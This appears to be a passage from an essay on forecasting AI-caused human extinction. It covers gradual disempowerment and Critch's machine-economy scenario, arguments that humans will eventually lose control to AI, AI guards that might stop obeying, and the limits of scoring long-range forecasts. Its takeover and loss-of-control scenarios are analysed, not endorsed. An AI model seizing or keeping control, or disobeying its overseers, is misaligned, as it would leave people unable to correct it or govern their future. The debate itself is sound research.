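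Kasirzadeh counts an unrecoverable decline as an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster who uses her scenario to estimate the probability of extinction has to add a further step in which everyone dies. The wars would be the most likely cause, perhaps with one of those pathogens, and the obstacles that the RAND team described would apply again. If a famine after the collapse killed the last people instead, it probably wouldn't count as direct extinction.

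### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh leave out most of how people would respond to these developments. Both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they show society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which would be very unusual in history.

Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Likewise, people who expect AI to take their livelihoods might organise against it long before it can. He calls this kind of social upheaval a "social singularity", and thinks that it, as well as AI itself, could cause some of the most serious disruption.

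In considering resistance, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments, and that a country that refused to hand power to AI would fall behind those that did. The world's strongest economies could then be the ones where people have the least say. They describe restrictions on AI as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the whole process.

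Jedlička's criticism is a stronger argument against a smooth decline than for safety. Resistance might stop the process in some countries, and humanity would survive if people held out anywhere. But resistance could also lead to a war, fought with AI weapons, between people who want to keep AI and people who want to destroy it. Such a war would make a slow decline a risk for both the thirty-year and the ten-thousand-year question.

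### Andrew Critch and the machine economy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives the best-known estimate for a gradual route to extinction, which is also one of the highest. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch 2024), he puts humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15% and divides the other 85% between two routes.

| Route to extinction | Total | Most of the risk | When the last people die |
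|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28 points by 2030 | Before 2040 |
| People gradually hand over the Earth to AGI | 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

The second route is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. Critch's dates put at least 68 of the 85 percentage points by October 2056, the deadline for the thirty-year question. Gradual disempowerment is therefore not always a reason to give a low thirty-year estimate and a high ten-thousand-year one.

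In this scenario, every AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Critch divides industry into a "machine economy", which includes mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, and a "human economy", which includes farming, health care, education and entertainment. Once AI can run the whole machine economy, its companies can sell to each other and no longer need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people. The human economy shrinks, and eventually pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict kill everyone.

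Critch expects some people to help this along. He calls the acceptance that machines will replace humanity, including people alive today, "successionism". Some successionists dislike humanity, some regard AI systems as its children, and others care more about their own short-term goals. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and thinks more than 1% of AI developers, perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. These are personal impressions, and people who say humanity deserves to be replaced may behave differently once their own lives are in danger.

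The hardest step to believe is that this minority prevails, because the other 90% or more would also have obedient AI systems and a strong motive to use them once people began to die. Critch answers that competition strengthens whoever cares least about keeping humans involved. That could happen, but it would have to happen almost everywhere and within about twenty years.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that AI advanced enough to replace all human industry would also make it much easier to kill everyone quickly, so somebody would probably do that first, deliberately or by accident. Someone replying on LessWrong similarly thought that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the likelier cause. These objections are more about the order of events than the danger, and a forecaster who agreed with them might move some of Critch's 50% to a faster route without lowering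 the total.

Much of the 50% would probably count as direct extinction anyway, because falling birth rates would be far too slow for Critch's timetable. Something would have to kill people, such as factories that poison the air or a war in which AI plays a decisive part.

Critch proposes keeping the human economy large and profitable, so that powerful companies have a financial interest in keeping people alive. He co-founded a health-care company partly for this reason. People might also ask their obedient AI systems to negotiate an end to the competition. This would require systems that are good at designing fair agreements and owners willing to accept one.

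### When is replacement extinction?

Colbourn (2023), in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, asked people who weren't very worried about AGI what they expected to happen instead. One respondent, whom another participant calls Matthew, was apparently Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI. The respondent put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone in the single digits, but gave a higher probability, without a number, to extinction or disempowerment from any cause, "especially over very long time horizons".

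Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls the probability of human extinction directly caused by AI "very low". This may or may not be lower than the 2023 estimate, since 1% could fit both descriptions. He sees no evidence that current AI systems are only pretending to behave well. He also argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That comparison is reassuring about accidents that people survive, but much less so about one that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

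Barnett calls human extinction by AI a "catastrophe of replacement", because the AI systems would probably survive and build their own civilisation, whereas an asteroid could leave the planet dead. He thinks this would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not for the long-term future of intelligence. Toby Tremlett replied that the AI systems might not survive either. If someone used AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone before machines could run power stations by themselves, the AI systems would lose power soon after the last people died.

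The economist Robin Hanson questions whether being replaced by AI is a special danger at all. He calls AI systems humanity's "mind children" and expects them to displace us as descendants normally displace their ancestors, often with values that the ancestors would have disliked. A person from the year 1000 would find much of modern life shocking, and people in the year 5000 might seem just as strange to us even if nobody had invented computers. Hanson puts the chance that one AI suddenly improves itself and takes over, a scenario that worries many other people, at well below 1%.

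The comparison with children works for values and power but less well for survival, because there are still human beings after children replace their parents. The Neanderthals might be a closer comparison. They disappeared as modern humans spread, and biologists call them extinct even though many people today have some Neanderthal ancestors. Their surviving genes may make the extinction seem less of a loss.

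Succession and extinction can therefore both happen. Humanity is extinct when the last human dies, even if the machines that remain have moral value. Whether those machines count as successors depends on other things, such as whether they are conscious, whether they care about anything people cared about, and perhaps whether people agreed to the change. Bostrom imagines a technologically brilliant civilisation in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological brains can have moral value.

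### Is loss of control only a matter of time?

According to one argument, humans will eventually lose control to AI because they have to keep control in every century, while AI systems that can hold on to it need to gain it only once. New and more capable systems will keep getting chances to take control, and competition will keep tempting companies and governments to hand over a little more of it.

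Whether loss of control is certain in the long run depends on how quickly the yearly risk falls. It is certain if the yearly risks add up to infinity. If their sum is finite and no single year's risk is 100%, people have some chance of keeping control forever. Each row of the table starts with a risk of 10% per century.

| Chance of losing control | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every century | 99.997% | Certain |
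| 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, 2.5% in the fourth, and so on | 41% | Certain |
| 10% in the first century, then half as much in each one that follows | 19% | 19% |

Calling loss of control "inevitable" can mislead. In the middle row, loss of control is certain given unlimited time, but people are still more likely than not to be in charge ten thousand years from now.

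People might also find a way to make their control permanent. If each century they have a 2% chance of permanently losing control and a 1% chance of permanently securing it, the probability that they eventually lose it is 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. Anyone who claims that the loss is inevitable therefore needs to explain why people have no chance of securing control permanently.

One way to secure control would be through lasting institutions, but no government has survived anywhere near ten thousand years, and the papacy is not much more than 1,900 years old. AI might help institutions last longer, since a machine could follow the same constitution for far longer than any line of officials, though it could preserve a dictatorship just as well.

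An aligned AI could also act as a guard and stop anyone from building a dangerous one. People would keep control only if the guard continued to follow their instructions. Otherwise they would have handed power to a ruler and would have to hope that it stayed kind. Kulveit and colleagues see a similar problem with using the state to protect people from the economy, because the state itself then becomes something people can't control.

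Human enhancement might let people keep up with AI. In the discussion Colbourn started, the writer who seems to be Barnett doubted this, because he expected AI to outperform people at almost every mental task before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. He thought merging with AI might help people keep pace with it but would not let them overtake it. Another participant replied that frightened people would work hard to make such copies competitive and might pass laws that favour them. That could work, at least partly, but the people who stayed in control might not be human in the present sense.

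Even if humans were certain to lose control to AI, their extinction would not be certain. Charlie Guthmann, commenting on Barnett's post, imagined someone five million years ago who learned that humans would exist and tried to predict what would happen to chimpanzees. That person might have predicted that humans would dominate, been less confident that chimpanzee numbers would fall, and been less confident still that chimpanzees would go extinct. Chimpanzees now have no control over what happens to their forests, but so far they have not gone extinct.

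People who lost control to AI would be at its mercy for as long as it stayed in control. If humans lost control peacefully in 2200, and the AI systems in charge had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone in each later year, the total risk over the rest of the ten thousand years would be about 9%. Such an extinction would count as direct even though nobody died when AI took control, but the risk would not appear in the thirty-year estimate.

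### What delay would achieve

Barnett believes that slowing down AI would do little to reduce the risk of extinction, and that many people would die waiting for better medicine. A ten-year delay, he writes, could mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one percentage point.

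That number looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade, and AI could hardly save them all. But his comparison still holds with a lower number if only people alive today matter. One percentage point of extinction risk then equals 80 million expected deaths, so delaying AI by a year is worth it only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 percentage points, or by less if AI would save only some of the 60 million.

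The calculation changes if future generations matter too. In a reply to Barnett's post, David Denkenberger argued that a future under human control would almost certainly differ in value from one under AI control, so the choice between them has enormous consequences. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today might only postpone the loss of control. People would then gain a short time, on an astronomical scale, in charge of the Earth rather than billions of years in charge of the universe.

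Denkenberger agreed that people will probably lose control eventually, but said Barnett was treating a high probability as certainty. He argued that even with a 99.9999999% chance of losing control, the stakes would remain astronomical if a future with humanity in control is much better. Barnett's post gives Bostrom's figure of more than 10²³ future lives. A one in a billion chance of that many lives is worth 10¹⁴ lives on average, over ten thousand times the number of people alive now.

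The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that keeping control would be valuable. A delay is justified only if it makes lasting control more likely. Vasco Grilo also doubted that the difference between the two futures would last, and asked whether dinosaurs would have objected to an extinction that helped mammals, and eventually humans, to emerge. Barnett and Denkenberger nearly agree on the forecast itself, with 99% and 100% as the probabilities that people will lose control.

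Delaying superintelligence affects the thirty-year estimate more clearly than the ten-thousand-year one. If a treaty postpones superintelligence from 2050 to 2060, the thirty-year estimate no longer includes the risk that comes with its arrival, but the ten-thousand-year estimate still does unless people use the extra decade to reduce that risk.

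## Whether extinction can be forecast decades or millennia ahead

If governments postpone superintelligence by treaty and humanity survives to October 2056, some people will credit the treaty and others will say there was never any danger. Survival would be consistent with both explanations, and with a thirty-year extinction forecast of 0.01%, 1% or 20%.

### Why the usual way of grading forecasts fails

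Researchers usually grade forecasters with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so someone who gives it 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Low scores are good. The score rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is p, and announces f, expects to score

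p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

which is smallest when f equals p.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to apply the formula's term for that outcome. The remaining term, (1 − p)f², is smallest when f is zero. A forecaster who cares only about her record should therefore call extinction impossible, whatever she believes. Prize money has the same flaw, since she can collect it only if humanity survives.

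Survival is also very weak evidence about whose forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction in the next thirty years, another gives 0.01%, and an onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the thirty years, the onlooker should raise the probability that the lower forecast is right from 50% to only 50.2%. To favour it by 20 to 1, she would have to see humanity survive about 300 such periods, or nine thousand years, with the forecasters giving the same two probabilities for each period.

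In other subjects, forecasters can prove themselves by answering many questions, and according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 to tell consistent accuracy from luck. Superforecasters have such records, but on events much less unusual than extinction. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used events that the question writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, such as the fall of a government. They expect the methods from those tournaments to help less as events get rarer, but they don't know how quickly the benefit disappears. A superforecaster might be no better than anyone else at telling a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 10,000.

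### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the organisers of the 2022 tournament used for dates after 2030, avoids the wait by paying forecasters to predict each other's answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the incentives with three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all do careful research and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all do no work and answer zero. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone.

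Careful research becomes the winning strategy on two conditions. Bob and Charlie must know that at least one forecaster always does the research, and everyone must expect careful people to reach the same answer. The tournament did not meet the second condition. After months of argument, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters', so a forecaster who had done all the reading still had to guess her colleagues' opinions.

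If Clara believes the risk is 2% but expects a panel to say 0.1%, she earns most by predicting 0.1%. Karger and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a panel with a strong record, which is reassuring only if that record is relevant to the question.

Clara would also have a reason to ignore a discovery that nobody else had made. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of making the same discovery, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. Anonymous teams make it harder for friends on opposite sides to agree on their answers in advance.

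In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking about 1,300 people to forecast ten things for the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. On another measure, which took account of how uncertain people were, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

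Reciprocal scoring can make people work carefully without making their forecasts much worse. But the superforecasters were better than everyone else at forecasting the weather and oil prices, so people who tried to predict their answers had a reason to be accurate. We can't check a panel's extinction forecasts in the same way, and if its members share a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake.

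*The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* compares long-range tournament forecasts to opinion polls. The comparison seems fair for forecasts of extinction by 2100. A good reciprocal score usefully shows that someone knows what other thoughtful people believe, but it can't show that those people are right.

### How well people have forecast 25 years ahead

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many long-range forecasts were too vague to score, or nobody kept the data needed to score them. Some of the clear ones did well. For example, a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. But population changes slowly, and most people alive in 2000 had already been born by 1980.

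*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well they told events that happened from events that didn't. A score of 1 means a forecaster always gave higher probabilities to the events that happened, and guessing gives a score of 0.5.

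| Subject and forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear weapons specialists were hardly less accurate when they forecast further ahead. On average they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India chances of between 71% and 75% of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three did. The other forecasters gave these countries only slightly better than even odds. Specialists in borders, by contrast, were no better than other forecasters at predicting border changes.

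Tetlock and colleagues think the spread of nuclear weapons was easier to forecast than border changes because a country needs a few definite things to build the weapons, including the technology and a government that wants them. Borders can change in many ways that have little in common. AI-caused extinction resembles both. An AI would need certain abilities, such as operating without people, and forecasters can look for those, but it could use them in any number of ways. Forecasters also have no earlier case of extinction by AI to study, whereas the nuclear specialists could study countries that had already built a bomb.

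These results come from a small study of questions that the researchers chose partly because forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering them well. The participants spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding anything below 5% to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. On that scale, a 4% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance would both have been recorded as zero.

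When a forecaster's five-year estimate was 10% or more, their estimates for 10 and 25 years were usually lower than a constant yearly risk would imply. They seem to have started with the five-year figure and adjusted it too little. The AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% both with and without a hundred-year deadline may have done something similar. For a period of ten thousand years, it is safer to ask people for a yearly risk and how they expect it to change, then calculate the total risk from their answers.

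In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better scores so far because there was no nuclear attack by 2022, but an attack before 2007 would have given them the worse scores. Tetlock and colleagues conclude more generally that a sudden disaster will make the best forecasters look bad if they gave it a lower probability than everyone else did. By the same logic, the superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction by AI will look better than the experts' higher ones every year unless and until it happens.

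Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such disasters, because it penalises people much more for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gave the event 1% gets a penalty of 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998, which is almost the same. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. This would help with forecasts of nuclear attacks or AI disasters that leave survivors, but not with forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

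### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But the AI outcomes surprised both groups, and the table shows the probabilities they had given to those outcomes.

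| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' higher estimates of extinction do not necessarily deserve more trust than the superforecasters' lower ones. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and were less accurate as a result. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters expected 320,000 tonnes, and the true figure was about 10,000.

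The olympiad result is also mainly evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and much less about what it would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the correlations between people's scores on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. This weakens the argument that better forecasters worry less about extinction by AI. The tournament's earlier results seemed to support that argument, because the people with the best reciprocal scores had given unusually low estimates of this risk. It now looks as though low estimates were associated with skill at predicting colleagues' answers rather than events. The evidence is weak either way, because 38 questions are far fewer than the hundred or so needed to separate skill from luck.

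Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rule of always predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. It is a good rule for most purposes, but it would put the risk of extinction at zero every year, even if extinction were about to happen.

The next large group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. The results will show who understood AI's progress better, and perhaps whether people who forecast accurately over eight years tend to share a particular view of extinction.

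### When a change of format changes the answer

Forecasters' estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from all causes and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, it asked for odds in the form "1 in so many" and gave examples of very unlikely events. The median for extinction from all causes was then about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

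No argument about AI has ever changed a group's estimate that much. Most of these people probably felt that extinction was very unlikely without having a number in mind, so they looked for an answer that sounded unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 100, that might be 2 or 5. But 5 out of 100 is 1 in 20, which sounds alarmingly likely next to examples with odds of one in hundreds of thousands.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why errors can get so large. Someone who knows nothing about Tanzania can still guess that it has more than ten thousand people, or it would be famous as a tiny state, and fewer people than the whole world. That leaves about five orders of magnitude in which to be wrong. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit, since an event can be a million or a trillion times less likely than it seems.

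The experiment doesn't show that 1 in 15 million is the better estimate. The examples could have lowered people's answers just as the percentage scale raised them. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show which mattered more. People who have spent months on the subject may also be less easily swayed than the public. Still, anyone who gives 1% for the thirty-year question should check whether they would also say "1 in 100" just after hearing the odds of being struck by lightning.

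The problem is probably less serious for the ten-thousand-year question, because many people give larger answers to it. Clara's 30% is about 1 in 3 in the other format, and she is unlikely to have meant 1 in 3 million.

### A government forecast for ten thousand years

The American government once needed a forecast covering ten thousand years. It planned to bury waste from nuclear weapons production at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed about 650 metres beneath the New Mexico desert, and federal rules required the site to contain the waste for that long. The salt had been there for some 250 million years, so geologists could predict much of its behaviour. A bigger worry was that people would forget about the waste and drill into it while looking for oil or minerals.

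In 1990 Sandia National Laboratories, which was studying the site's safety, recruited sixteen experts, including physicists, historians, lawyers and futurists. It divided them into four teams and asked each team how societies might develop and how likely people would be to break into the repository by accident. The teams divided the problem into parts, such as the level of technology, the demand for minerals and whether anyone would still remember the waste, and gave probabilities for the different possibilities. Carlsmith later used the same basic method for AI.

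Each team gave a joint answer. Sandia's analysts turned these into a range of possible drilling rates, which could change over the centuries, and used them in a computer model of how radioactive material might escape. A separate panel judged how long warning markers would last and whether people would still understand them.

The Environmental Protection Agency did not want its licensing decision to depend on speculation about the distant future. Its 1996 rules required the plant's operators to assume that society would not change and to base the drilling rate on the previous hundred years of drilling in the region. That gave about 47 boreholes per square kilometre over ten thousand years. The operators claimed that their markers would prevent 99% of the drilling for several centuries, but the agency refused to let them count that reduction. The plant opened in 1999.

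The case shows that experts can produce ten-thousand-year probabilities when asked, and that a government may still prefer a crude assumption that everyone can check. AI forecasters can't use the same assumption, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and a society that stayed as it is now would never build the systems they are worried about.

The government's use of the final numbers is more helpful. The rules required the chance of the site releasing more than a set amount of radioactive material to be below 1 in 10, and the chance of it releasing ten times that amount to be below 1 in 1,000. The operators needed a convincing argument that the probability was below the limit, not an exact probability for the year 12,000.

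### Can the end be easier to predict than the path?

Sandia's experts had a hard job because they had to imagine how people would live. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some questions about the future are much easier. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, a beginner who plays chess against the best computer program can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nearly every path that begins with someone building superintelligence by anything like today's methods ends in extinction, so they don't need to know which path the world will take.

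Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a person can predict an outcome without knowing the path to it. But people trust forecasts that ice will melt or that a chess program will win because they have seen both happen many times, and nobody has seen what a superintelligence does. To show that nearly every path ends in extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument about what goals such a system would have and what it would be able to do, and sceptics dispute both points.

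An argument that something will eventually happen also doesn't establish when. An ice cube melts in a minute or two in hot water but takes hours in a refrigerator. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the probability of extinction within ten thousand years is high unless people never build superintelligence or find a much safer way to build it. The probability within thirty years would still depend on when someone builds it. This is one of the few kinds of argument that are more useful for the longer forecast.

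Barnett is far more doubtful about long-range prediction. He points out that economists have plenty of data on housing policy and still disagree about its effects over twenty or thirty years. He writes that claiming to know a policy's effects over billions of years is "simply not credible".

Barnett's argument is about the effects of a decision, which are harder to predict than whether something will eventually happen. An actuary can be sure that nearly everyone alive today will be dead by 2150 without knowing how a new bus route will affect the number of people alive then. Barnett himself predicts an eventual outcome when he suggests that delaying AI might only postpone a loss of human control that will come anyway. His doubts also don't imply that the risk of extinction is low, because if we can't predict anything about the year 9000, we can't predict that people will be alive then.

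Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, thinks predictability depends on the question. If someone described a rainforest to him, he couldn't guess which animals lived there, but he could guess that they ate food and drank water. His chimpanzee example fits this, because the prediction he would have trusted least, that chimpanzees would die out, is the one that has not come true. Extinction that AI *directly* causes is a similarly specific outcome, and is harder to forecast than which species or machines will dominate.

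**Measuring distance by change.** In another comment on Barnett's post, Vasco Grilo suggested that forecasts are limited by how much the world changes before the forecast date, rather than by how many years pass. As a first approximation, he proposed that how far ahead people can predict is inversely proportional to the world economy's growth rate. If growth became ten times as fast, someone who can now predict a few decades ahead could predict only a few years ahead.

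Faster economic growth from AI could make the thirty-year question much harder than it looks. At 3% growth a year, the world economy becomes about 2.4 times as large in thirty years. If AI raised growth to 30%, the economy would grow that much in less than three and a half years, and the thirty years to 2056 would contain as much growth as about 270 years at today's pace. Forecasting 2056 would then be a little like forecasting today from the 1750s.

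Grilo's measure could also make the ten-thousand-year question easier than it looks. Growth of 3% a year can't last that long, because the economy would become about 10¹²⁸ times as large, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If growth slowed to an average of 0.01% a year, the ten thousand years after that would contain only about as much growth as 34 years do now. Most of the change, and so most of the difficulty, might fall in the first few centuries.

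Economic growth is a rough measure of change, as Grilo acknowledges with the phrase "first approximation." A war between AI systems could start suddenly while the economy is growing slowly, and the economy could grow fast without much changing the balance of power between people and machines. But Grilo is right that the number of years can hide how much will change, so someone who thinks AI will transform the world by 2056 can't assume that thirty years is a short time to forecast.

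### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. Insurers can rely on past cases, but no past cases closely resemble superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using well-tested physics, but AI has no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a number on it makes it look more scientific than it is. They also suspect forecasters overestimate very small risks, since their track records would not reveal the mistake.

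They also argue that a democratic government should be able to justify its restrictions on people to the public, and that it can't do so with estimates that reasonable people are free to reject. Better forecasting methods would not fully answer this objection, because even an accurate estimate might not persuade people who couldn't check it.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had already replied to a related criticism from Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, who wanted governments to guard against extreme risks without relying on tournament forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues answered that governments can't guard against everything, and that anyone who chooses which dangers to prepare for is implicitly judging how probable they are. Without such judgements, a frightening story would be enough to stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

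The same reply applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, though they lean the other way. A government that does nothing about AI because it distrusts the numbers is acting as though the risk were small, and it has no better evidence that the risk is small than its critics have that it is large. Their point about democracy still holds, but it is a reason to choose policies that people with different estimates could accept.

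Published estimates can help people find such policies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ezra Karger said that policy debates are harder when people have no reference set of probabilities to compare with their own views. The superforecasters and the experts might both be wrong, but a reader can say whether she is more worried than they are, and why. Karger also said that researchers should track how these beliefs change over time. A group that doubles its estimate in two years may have noticed something, even if neither estimate was accurate.

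Many decisions don't require a precise estimate. Suppose a safety programme would cost the United States $100 billion and cut the thirty-year risk of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of 340 million American lives at $10 million and ignores everyone else, the programme is worth its cost as long as the risk is above about 0.03%.

| Thirty-year risk | Value of cutting it by a tenth |
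|---|---|
| 1 in 3 million (from Grilo's guess, all causes) | $110 million |
| 0.07% (superforecasters, adjusted to 2056) | $240 billion |
| 1.3% (AI experts, adjusted to 2056) | $4.4 trillion |
| 10% (Hinton's lower figure) | $34 trillion |

The last three estimates differ by a factor of more than 140 but support the same decision. Only someone with a view close to Grilo's would reject the programme, so the government could focus on whether that view is right rather than on whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

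The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by a tenth. Barnett considers forecasts of a policy's effects especially unreliable, and nobody could check this one afterwards. If the programme cut the risk by only a thousandth, the risk would have to be above about 3% to justify the cost. Thresholds are even less helpful over ten thousand years, because little that a government does now could reliably change the risk in the year 7000.

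Karger and colleagues therefore set the more modest goal of improving forecasts of existential risk one to five years ahead, and they argue that even a small improvement would be worth having. If a government learned in time that AI systems were becoming able to survive without their developers, it could act, whatever it believed about the year 2100.

More drastic policies need a higher probability of extinction to justify them because people give up more. *If Anyone Builds It* is wary of p(doom) figures but argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify immediately shutting down the whole field of AI. That depends on how much a shutdown would lower the risk and what people would lose by it. Barnett could accept the 5% and still oppose the shutdown, given his view of what people would lose through delay and how little it would achieve.
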